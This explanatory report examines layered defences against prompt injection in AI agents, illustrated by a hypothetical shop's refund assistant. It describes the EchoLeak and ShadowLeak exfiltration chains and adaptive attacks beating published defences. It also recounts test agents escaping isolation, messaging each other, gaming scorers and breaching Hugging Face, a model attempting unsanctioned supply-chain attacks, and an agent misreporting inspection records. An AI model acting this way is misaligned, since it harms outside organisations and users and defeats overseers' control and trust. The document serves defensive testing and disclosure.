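| The employee's own judgement | The employee notices that a stranger's email shaped the answer | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

The list of approved sites should have been the most dependable of these controls, because the browser only had to compare an address with a list, whereas the classifier had to judge what an email meant. The browser did this correctly and would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's site. The mistake was to approve a service that forwarded requests, which indirectly approved any site the service could reach. Microsoft's defences include deterministic blocking of known methods of exfiltration (sending data out), but EchoLeak shows that a fixed rule can't block a route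 that its writers overlooked.

The classifier, the link filter and the list worked in different ways, so they might well have made independent mistakes on ordinary emails. They failed together because Aim Security looked for an attack that would defeat all of them. Reddy and Gujral conclude that each control failed under "modest adversarial pressure". That is hard to establish because public material doesn't show how much work Aim Security's researchers did or how many of their attempts failed.

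None of these weaknesses would have leaked the data by itself. A security team that rated the overlooked link format alone might reasonably have called it minor. Microsoft rated the complete vulnerability 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Microsoft told customers in its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), that it had fully mitigated the flaw and that they didn't need to do anything. It also said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

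There is less public detail about the repair than about the attack. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the overlooked link format and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages out of some contexts. Keeping those messages out interrupts the attack much earlier, because Copilot can't follow instructions it never reads. However, it also prevents Copilot from using an outside email that the employee wants it to consider. Reddy and Gujral don't describe any repair to the approved service that passed requests on.

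The researchers also set out which defences should stop each part of such an attack. These judgements are theoretical because they ran no experiments, although one passage refers to "our tests". They expect human approval to stop five of the six parts, which looks optimistic given that professional testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Their case for strict limits on where the browser can send requests is stronger, provided somebody checks what each approved service can do.

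A related flaw, ShadowLeak, shows how an attack can also avoid the victim's monitoring. It affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when the agent was connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent send inbox data to an attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the service's side, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring of its computers might have no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. The case isn't evidence of an attack on real victims.

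Fixing EchoLeak didn't rid Copilot of command-injection flaws. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes another one, which could let an unauthorised attacker obtain information.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was an internal evaluation with reduced refusals, not a customer product, and used ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards.

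OpenAI had a good reason to switch off those safeguards, because they would have hidden what the models could do. But without them, preventing harm depended much more on isolation.

The test environment was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. It let them install software through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store. In its technical report, OpenAI says that many workloads shared one Artifactory credential. Agents used this access to leave messages for one another. In May some also reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, and in June others used a different flaw to gain administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, but agents soon found another flaw that let them reach the internet again.

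Isolation between agents, limits on administrator access and separation from the internet all depended partly on Artifactory. On 9 July, OpenAI's other network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, but the agent then got around them through Artifactory. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and were trying to learn how to trick the automated scorer.

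OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent taking part in the messaging and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the evaluation, where they saw agents using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The alert had reached people who could have intervened, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test, and the activity continued.

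A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity had made Artifactory unavailable. This time, staff found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the store offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable routes they had found. The incident response leaders still didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July with new agents that still had impossible tasks and access to the same kind of package store. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

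The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, then disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Another internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to files containing Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved. This helped explain the attack, but Hugging Face had already stopped it.

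OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, the system prompt and software from its coding product could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run OpenAI tested. METR thought the disabled classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it had agreed with OpenAI not to assess the safeguards' effectiveness in the investigation.

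These results are a reason not to treat the breach as a measurement of customer products, but they are weaker evidence that the safeguards would have contained the agents. The recorded agents had never faced the automatic reviewer, so the test can't show how they would have responded to being blocked by it. One agent had already responded to a network block by finding another route.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. An earlier page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the evaluation, which staff chose not to do on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That change may be as important as the better monitoring, because staff are now supposed to pause when they are unsure about an alert, rather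 than let the activity continue.

### When more layers still help

Multiple layers are worth having even when their mistakes are correlated. In the worked example, one layer stops about 90% of attacks and three stop 98.5%. Only five of the 9,800 easier attacks get past all three, which matches the result of multiplying the layers' miss rates for that group. A shop that mostly faces casual attempts by customers can therefore gain a lot from ordinary layers.

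Layers can also make a deliberate attack take more work. After the EchoLeak researchers got past Copilot's classifier and link filter, their attack still needed the employee to click a link. To remove the click, they also had to find a way around the browser's list. Nobody would do that much work to steal a small sum once, but an attacker could reuse the method against many companies, so the work per victim might be small.

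How much harder extra layers make an attack depends heavily on whether the attacker can work on one layer at a time. Suppose an attack must satisfy four conditions, and each guess has a one-in-100 chance of satisfying each condition. If the attacker can see when he has satisfied one and keep that part while he works on the next, he needs about 400 guesses on average. If he learns only whether all four are satisfied, he needs about 100 million. OpenAI's claim that independent controls force attackers to get past all of them simultaneously is much less true when error messages reveal which control stopped an attack.

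The shop should therefore avoid telling a customer which detector blocked his email. It can still tell Lena to log in or send a photograph, because an honest customer needs to know how to support her claim. An attacker could still practise by renting the same assistant from the same supplier and testing attacks on that copy, where the shop would see none of the failed attempts.

Extra layers also create more chances to notice an attack, but only if failed attempts leave a record the attacker can't alter and someone responds to any warning. In the Hugging Face case, the alerts of 27 June and 5 July gave OpenAI two chances to intervene before the breach. OpenAI did much more after the second alert, but then restarted the evaluations before it understood how the agents were working together.

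For the shop, the most useful extra layer is one that doesn't depend on judging the same text, such as the refund service, which takes the payment account from the shop's own records. To keep that protection separate, the shop should run the service under credentials the assistant can't use to change the service's rules, and store the log where neither the assistant nor the service can delete it. The shop should also keep the £60 limit when it buys a better detector, unless it is willing to accept a larger loss each time the detector is wrong.

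## What does a test have to do to find the gaps?

Testers have to attack the shop's whole assistant to find out which attacks get past the detector, the model and the refund service together, because separate checks of each can't show this. Many published tests cover only part of a system, often because the testers wanted to study the model. A success rate therefore means little until a reader knows which controls were running.

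### What was switched on

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the detectors that normally block hacking by the model, and gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had apparently failed. Each exercise listed the networks Astra was allowed to attack. Other language models simulated the network, the internet and the people Astra contacted, so nothing real was at risk.

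In 29% of runs, Astra tried to get malicious code into a software project outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

The 29% is how often the model tries something forbidden in situations designed to tempt it. It doesn't measure how often a customer's copy of Astra would succeed, and Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. AISI turns classifiers off to measure a model's underlying capabilities, and it said of an earlier test that such conditions don't reflect how the public gets these models. The simulation adds uncertainty because Astra sometimes noticed errors in it and gave them as a reason to go ahead, though it also attacked targets it had described as probably real.

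The instructions also mattered. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks by Astra in early testing, adding a sentence that ruled out everything not listed cut these attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Help Net Security's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), therefore describes those four runs better than it describes the 29%. If one sentence can change the result this much, a test of the shop's assistant has to use the shop's own system prompt.

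Changing which forbidden action a test makes available can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI also gave Astra, without cyber safeguards, very hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the software around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. So Astra looks worse than Sol in AISI's test and much better in OpenAI's. The results can both be right, because AISI's test involved attacking an outside project, while OpenAI's involved attacking the test's own software.

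Neither test is very informative about refunds. An OpenAI test comes closer, with models working in simulated office applications under ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases and Astra in 6.8%. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%. A shop that compared the models without the policy would think Astra more than five times safer than Sol, when the ratio in normal use is less than two to one.

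Tests of a finished product can find flaws that tests of the model alone would miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacked ChatGPT Agent after its release. The team found two flaws in the ordinary software around the model and at first thought them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a way to hijack the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

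Even a test of a complete system may leave out the people who would respond to an attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, again with their safeguards off. The network had automated protection but no staff or AI system to respond to alarms, so the test couldn't show whether a security team would have interrupted the attack, which typically took GPT-6.2 Astra 15 hours. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. In the shop, a test will reveal that nobody is watching the dashboard only if the alerts go to the usual staff and the testers time the response.

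Realistic tests can do damage. In the summer of 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations took what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The shop should therefore test a copy of its assistant, with invented customers and a payment service that moves no money. The copy needs the same prompts, limits and permissions as the original, or it will have different gaps.

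### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

A fixed list of known attacks can miss gaps, because the developer of a defence may have trained it on similar attacks and a real attacker who fails will try something else. Testers often use such a list because it takes little effort and lets them compare systems.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by attacking twelve published defences. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed an attack, scored how close it came to succeeding, and used the promising attempts to write new ones. The researchers also held a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it handled their text.

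| Defence | How it works | Automated adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt that a program has optimised | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
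| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Gives a model a secret task that an injection would disrupt | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

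A fixed list of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%. Human attackers beat every challenge in the contest. On a subset of challenges where the researchers compared automated search with human attackers, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans, taken together, 100%.

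The rates in the table come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They also don't measure how much effort an attack takes. The researchers deliberately gave their programs plenty of computing power, and when they attacked detectors, the search had access to each detector's confidence score. A customer of the shop would see only the assistant's reply. Security researchers usually assume a well-informed attacker because designs leak and attackers share what works, but a breakable detector may be enough against someone making a casual attempt to get £40. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

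None of the twelve defences enforces permissions in code, so the results don't apply to CaMeL (which several of the same researchers helped develop) or to a refund service that checks who owns an order.

Few defences from 2026 have faced anything comparable. One exception is the warning against storing false memories that Pulipaka and colleagues tested. It lost most of its effect on one model once they developed attacks against it. OpenAI tested Astra with attackers that adjust their approach over several messages, and reports that it resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models. Those attackers were quite different from the ones used in Astra's training, which makes the result more convincing, but OpenAI ran the test itself and tested only the model. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for producing jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. None of this shows a complete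 commercial product withstanding an independent, adaptive test.

### One success in many attempts

Most benchmarks report how often a single attempt succeeds, while an attacker may need only one success in many attempts. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
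|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect injections in its internal automated test. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 330 attempts. If a shop locks each account after 20 rejected claims, someone with 50 accounts still gets 1,000 attempts.

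Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same text to the same model again may produce the same refusal, so the formula can overstate the risk. It can also understate the risk, because attackers who learn from each failure improve their chances.

An average success rate across scenarios doesn't show whether all of them are slightly vulnerable or a few are very vulnerable. Gray Swan, a company that runs attack contests, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks collected from contests earlier in 2026. OpenAI estimates a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario has the same chance of about 0.6% per attempt, 150 attempts would succeed in 59% of scenarios. If instead 8.5% of scenarios are easy and the rest are impossible, 150 attempts would still succeed in only 8.5%. OpenAI also charts the rates for one and ten attempts, which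 helps to tell these cases apart. Separate results for each scenario would help more, since the shop could see which ones to fix.

### What zero successes prove

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, attacked Claude Code in auto mode. It used 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested.

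That doesn't make the true success rate zero. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, n independent attempts will all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 720 independent attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario give the same model the same planted text, so they will tend to end the same way. If they always did, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the bound would be about 4%.

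The truth probably lies between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent results as

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the 720 attempts to about 195 and put the bound at 1.5%. A test with no successes gives no way to estimate the correlation, so a cautious reader should use 4%. More scenarios would tighten that bound, and more repeats wouldn't.

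Neither bound covers attacks adapted to the system, because both depend on future attacks resembling the 72 scenarios. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and used them unchanged on the newer ones. It also used its own software to connect the agents to a browser, and that software lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions.

*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) gives some idea of what adaptation can do. It generated multi-step attacks against Claude Code and allowed a limited number of attempts at each. Of 837 candidate attacks, 505 (60%) succeeded at least once. Against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 765 of 1,016 did (75%). These rates aren't comparable with the zero in 720, since each candidate had several chances to succeed and the goals and permission settings may have differed. But they are a reason to doubt that the zero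 means Claude Code can't be hijacked.

### Which control stopped the attack

The Trajectory Labs test also says little about auto mode's own contribution. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which would be two successes in 2,160 runs if the average covers the same three models. The models had resisted almost everything, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse overall, but its results are better evidence for the check on its actions. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of runs with full access and 5.83% with Codex's Auto-review, a drop from 137 successes to 42. (OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.)

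A test can measure what a control adds by comparing runs with it on and off, or by following each attack through the system. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang and Zhang (2026) followed attacks through 950 runs with five models. They put a unique marker in every planted instruction and logged whether it reached an agent, entered memory, passed to a second agent and appeared in an outgoing message.

In one set-up, an agent read a poisoned web page and saved a summary, then a second agent read the summary and sent a report. Every model saw the planted text. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, the marker always reached the outgoing message. GPT-5-mini saved it in 3 of 20 runs, and two Claude models saved it in none of 40. If the researchers had looked only at the final report, they might have thought the second Claude agent had refused an instruction it never received. That mistake would matter if someone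 later switched to a cheaper model for the summaries. In a small pilot with mixed pairs of models, Wang and Zhang found signs that Claude was less resistant when it read another model's summary.

Their interval for the 40 Claude runs is 0% to 8%, but it assumes the runs were independent. They set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in word choice, so repeated runs may have been near copies. The marker could also disappear from a summary while the instruction survived in other words. The planted instructions were undisguised, and Pulipaka and colleagues, using better-disguised text, got a later Claude model to store some false memories.

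A model can also resist an attack that arrives by one route but fail when it arrives by another. DeepSeek sent the attacker's message in none of 24 runs when the malicious text was already in its memory, but in all 8 runs when the text arrived in a tool's output. The shop therefore has to test emails, courier notes, gift messages and stored memories separately.

For each test, the shop's log should record whether the planted text reached the model, whether a detector flagged it, and whether the model refused. It should also record whether the model attempted the forbidden call anyway, whether code blocked the call, and whether the colleague heard about it and acted. The GAP benchmark scored attempted calls separately from the model's written replies. Suppose the shop tests two versions of its assistant with 200 courier notes that ask for a refund to a stranger's account.

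| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes sent | 200 | 200 |
| Stopped by the detector | 10 | 150 |
| Reached the model, which made no forbidden call | 20 | 48 |
| Forbidden calls blocked by the refund service | 170 | 2 |
| Refunds paid to the stranger | 0 | 0 |

Neither version loses money, but version A relies almost entirely on the refund service to prevent losses. If the shop later adds a tool for sending vouchers without checking who receives them, similar notes could succeed 170 times in version A and twice in version B.

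Even this log is incomplete, because the refund service in version B received only two forbidden calls. On the test copy, the shop can let the detector record its verdicts without blocking anything, so that every attack reaches the later controls. The shop can then count how many of the attacks that the detector missed also got past the later controls. Afterwards it should repeat the test with blocking on, to check that the detector's verdicts actually stop attacks.

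Payment records can show whether money moved. When the outcome is harder to judge, testers often use a model to grade it. Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack can fool the grader too, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

The log also has to show which action a control stopped. One scenario in *Blocking at the Boundary* has an agent reconcile refunds with orders, payments and returns. Without an attack, the agent issues two legitimate refunds and reports that a third order has already been refunded. In an attacked run, the legitimate refunds are mixed in with the steps that advance the attack. A checker that mistakenly blocked the first refund would prevent the harm, and a score for the whole run would count that as a success, even though the blocked refund was legitimate.

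### Harmless requests in the same test

An assistant that refuses every refund would pass every attack test, so a test needs harmless requests too. Wang and Zhang included 256 runs with no attack. The most informative harmless requests resemble attacks, such as a customer who really has moved house or a courier's genuine note asking to change a delivery date. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked so ordinary that detectors couldn't flag them without blocking far more legitimate text.

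Attacked runs should also include a legitimate task that the assistant can finish safely, so that it can't get the best score by doing nothing. In Wang and Zhang's tests, GPT-4o-mini completed the user's task in 90% of attacked runs, while 53% of the attacks succeeded. Many users would have got what they asked for and had no reason to suspect an attack, so the shop can't treat customer satisfaction as evidence of safety.

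The arithmetic for zero successes also applies to false alarms. If the assistant handles 100 honest claims without wrongly blocking any, the true rate could still be 3%, which at 1,000 refunds a day would mean 30 customers like Lena waiting for their money. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the shop would need about 600 honest claims with none wrongly blocked. It can take these from last month's emails, with the personal details changed, because it already knows the right outcome for each.

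## How is a gap documented, reported and shown to be closed?

Suppose the shop's testers get a refund paid to a stranger and report only that "the assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection". The engineer who receives this report can't tell which text carried the attack, whether any money was paid out or which program to change. She can also never close the finding, because every current language model is vulnerable to prompt injection to some degree. A better record would let someone who wasn't at the test repeat the attack, fix the cause and check the fix.

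### A completed record

This record is invented. The flaw is that the refund service pays whatever account the assistant specifies in the call, instead of the account used to buy the goods.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version and settings | Refund service 4.2; system prompt of 28 September; supplier's model as served on 5 October 2026; detector set to block; test copy with invented customers |
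| Attacker position | A courier who can type a delivery note but can't talk to the assistant |
| Control expected to act | The refund service, which should pay only the buyer's account |
| What it did | Paid the account named in the call |
| Evidence from logs | For each run: the note, the detector's verdict, the tool call and the payment |
| Successes out of attempts | 23 of 200 runs (40 notes, five runs each); 9 of the 40 notes worked at least once |
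| Where the other runs stopped | The detector blocked 120; in 57, the model made no forbidden call |
| Consequence | Up to £60 per order goes to a stranger, and no alert reaches staff |
| Severity | High |
| Root cause | The service trusts an account number that the model supplies |
| Owner | Payments engineering lead; deputy, support manager; repair due 12 October |
| Interim measure | From 5 October, a colleague handles refunds on any order with a courier's note |
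| Retest | 13 October, service 4.3, detector recording only: the 40 old notes and 40 new ones, five runs each. The service received 96 forbidden calls and paid no stranger. It paid all 300 honest refunds correctly |
| Status | Fixed |

The record gives successes by run and by note because five runs of one note aren't five independent tests. It also includes the settings, which can change the result. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated workplace tasks where a user pressed them to overstep. Across 180 scenarios, allowing ten turns of conversation instead of four raised the share of unsafe runs from 43.3% to 49.4%.

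The date matters because a supplier can change a hosted model without giving it a new version number. The assistant might behave differently the next day even though the shop's code is identical. If the supplier offers a fixed snapshot of the model, the record should name it.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

Jia and colleagues reviewed 170 runs that a model had judged unsafe. For each, they identified what triggered the failure, the earliest unsafe decision, the boundary the agent crossed and what it could safely have done instead.

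In one run, an agent handling a building permit looked up the inspection records, which showed that the building still needed a fire-safety reinspection. It then wrote in a summary that it had found no discrepancy. When the user pressed it to keep the work moving, it advanced the permit to final closeout.

Jia and colleagues mark the status-update call, where the harm appears, as the earliest unsafe step. But the agent had already misreported the records one turn earlier. Better training might make such misreporting rarer, but a more dependable fix would be for the permit software to read the inspection record directly before it accepts the update. Jia and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for the whole class of failures.

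Four causes account for 143 of the 170 runs: weak reasoning about authority (48), giving in to pressure (40), misreading the context (29) and poor reasoning about consequences (26). In 93 runs, the first unsafe step came within the agent's first two turns. The study also pairs types of failure with possible safeguards.

| Type of failure | Runs | Most common cause | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
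| Treating a question or draft request as an order to act | 19 | Misread context (19) | Confirmation that names the action and its target |
| Replacing the original goal | 13 | Gradual drift (13) | Explicit approval before the goal changes |
| Causing harmful side effects | 12 | Poor reasoning about consequences (9) | Checks on impact and on whether the action can be undone |
| Believing a false or outdated summary | 12 | Misread context (10) | Independent evidence before any change |

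The counts aren't failure rates. Llama-3.3-70B produced 50 of the runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only two, so the totals partly reflect which models' failures the researchers examined. Llama and GPT-4o-mini account for 27 of the 48 cases of weak reasoning about authority. The tools were simulated, and the safeguards are proposals. People checked a separate sample of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts and agreed with the model judge 78.1% of the time, but that check didn't cover the causes.

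A label such as "weak reasoning about authority" also describes what the model did without identifying the control that should have stopped it. Weng and colleagues, whose study of missing checks in open-source agents is discussed under detectors, used a stricter method, which was to assume that the program enforced one missing requirement and ask whether the attack would still work. Enforcing the requirement would have stopped the attack for 48 of the 290 gaps in exploitable code and narrowed it for 66. The other 176 were real omissions, but repairing them wouldn't have affected the attack.

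In the shop's case, this test points to the refund service. The detector missed some notes and the model obeyed some of those, but if the service had paid only the buyer, none of the 23 successful runs would have sent money to a stranger. A better detector would have stopped only some of those runs. The shop should still keep separate records for the detector and the model, since their weaknesses could matter elsewhere.

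The part that needs repair can also come well before the point where harm appears. Weng and colleagues describe an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, that asks a model whether a proposed tool call follows the security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the check returns "allow". Two later guards would block the call if the check reported its failure, but they receive only the "allow". The repair therefore belongs in the code that turns a failure into approval. The later guards work as designed, though someone who saw a harmful command run might blame them.

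### Why severity scores fit badly

Security teams commonly rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each from 0 to 10 based on how an attacker reaches the flaw and what damage follows. Weng and colleagues used CVSS to rate 60 exploitable mechanisms, of which 9 were critical, 21 high, 26 medium and 4 low. All 9 critical mechanisms were in places where the model's output chose the program's next step, became program data or ran as code.

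A CVSS base score has no field for how often an attack succeeds, such as 23 times in 200 attempts. It has only coarse categories for whether an attack is complex or depends on special conditions. A success rate can also change with the wording of a prompt, and assessors can disagree about the same flaw, as they did over EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw described earlier.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is developing an adaptation for agents called AIVSS. Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026) dates the current version to March. It starts from a CVSS version 4.0 score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

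Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor total covers ten characteristics, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The shop's assistant might get 1 each for acting without approval, taking instructions in ordinary language and keeping long-term memory. It might get 0.5 each for its limited tools, its use of context, its variable behaviour and its incomplete logs, and 0 for changing identity, working with other agents and modifying itself. That makes 5. Suppose the CVSS score is 5.3. With OWASP's default threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is

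(10 − 5.3) × 0.5 × 0.97 ≈ 2.3

With no mitigation, the score is 7.6, which OWASP classes as high. If the shop's interim measure counts as partial mitigation, a factor of 0.83 lowers the score to 6.3, or medium.

This shows better than CVSS alone why the same flaw matters more in an agent that can pay out money. The uplift also helps in choosing a fix when it accounts for most of the score. In OWASP's example, a flaw rated 2.1 reaches 7.1 in an agent, and OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the patch.

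But AIVSS still leaves out the measured success rate. The shop's score would be 7.6 whether the attack worked in 1 run of 200 or in 199. The nearest factor is variable behaviour, which can change this score by less than half a point and gives a less predictable agent a higher score even if the attack works less often. AIVSS also multiplies the score by 0.67 when mitigation is strong, so a strongly mitigated flaw cannot score above 6.7, however much damage is still possible. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and expects to adjust it as organisations report results.

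OWASP warns against averaging the scores or treating 9.4 and 9.7 as meaningfully different. It is also developing a decision-tree method that leads to a recommended action. For the shop, "high, 23 of 200 runs, up to £60 each, no alert" is more useful than a score of 7.6 alone.

### Public records and their omissions

Outsiders learn about gaps from public records such as OWASP's risk lists and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. These don't replace the records kept by the organization that runs the system.

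| Form | Main purpose | What it tends to omit |
|---|---|---|
| System card | A developer describes a model's tests and safeguards | The tools, permissions and prompts that each business adds |
| Penetration-test report | Testers tell an owner how they broke in | Usually everything, as far as the public is concerned, because the report is confidential |
| CVE entry with a CVSS score | Everyone can refer to one flaw by one name | Success rates, and how flaws combine |
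| MITRE ATLAS and OWASP categories | Teams share a vocabulary for planning tests | Whether a particular product has the weakness |
| Incident database | Researchers can look up harm that has happened | Gaps that nobody has exploited or noticed, and often the technical cause |

OWASP acknowledges that its categories overlap. The shop's flaw would fit its headings for tool misuse, access control violation and instruction manipulation. A category helps a team find similar cases, but two teams may file the same flaw under different headings.

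The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known flaw an identifier. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that an entry establishes that a flaw exists, but not whether a given organisation should repair it first. Saeed Abbasi of Qualys, another security company, wanted entries to represent chains of flaws better. That would help with attacks like EchoLeak.

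It isn't settled which AI failures belong in the CVE catalogue. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA argues that a model by itself usually shouldn't get an identifier, because the vulnerabilities are in the software that loads and uses it. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in that answer, but a CVE working group on AI has reached a similar view. According to CVE Board minutes, the group has drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers and stressed that most problems arise in applications.

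The security company Zafran, in *No CVE, no problem*, describes one of the group's early distinctions. A prompt injection that only gets past a detector generally wouldn't qualify for an identifier, while one that exposes personal data could. By that standard, the shop's record describes a conventional flaw in the refund service, and the detector's misses would get no identifier. This is sensible for a catalogue of repairable products, but many gaps in refusal and detection will never appear there, so a shop can't take an empty search result as evidence that its supplier's model is safe.

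A related catalogue lists types of weakness rather than individual flaws. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024) reproduces the catalogue's entry for prompt injection, which recommends trying known attacks, adapting them to the system and reviewing the system's design.

Hosted services fit the CVE format poorly too. An entry normally lists the affected versions and the one to install, but a customer of a hosted model has nothing to install and may have no version number to check. The supplier could also fix a flaw and then reintroduce it with a new model. An entry for a hosted service should at least give the dates when the flaw was present and a way for customers to test for it.

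### Reporting to someone who can repair it

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the gap to the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Weng and colleagues did this with all 38 mechanisms they had triggered, and sent each maintainer a proposed patch with the report.

Who should receive the report depends on the root cause. The shop's payments team can repair the refund service without help. If the testers had found that the supplier's detector stopped responding when it received a very long email, the supplier would need the report, and the shop would need an interim measure until the supplier fixed the detector.

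Participants in the CVE forum complained of long, duplicated and false reports, many of them written with AI. They asked finders for the minimum detail needed to reproduce the problem, along with a demonstration, tests and, where possible, a patch. Short reports matter more as the number of reports grows. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a forecast of 70,135 new CVE entries in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wants AI companies more closely involved in the programme.

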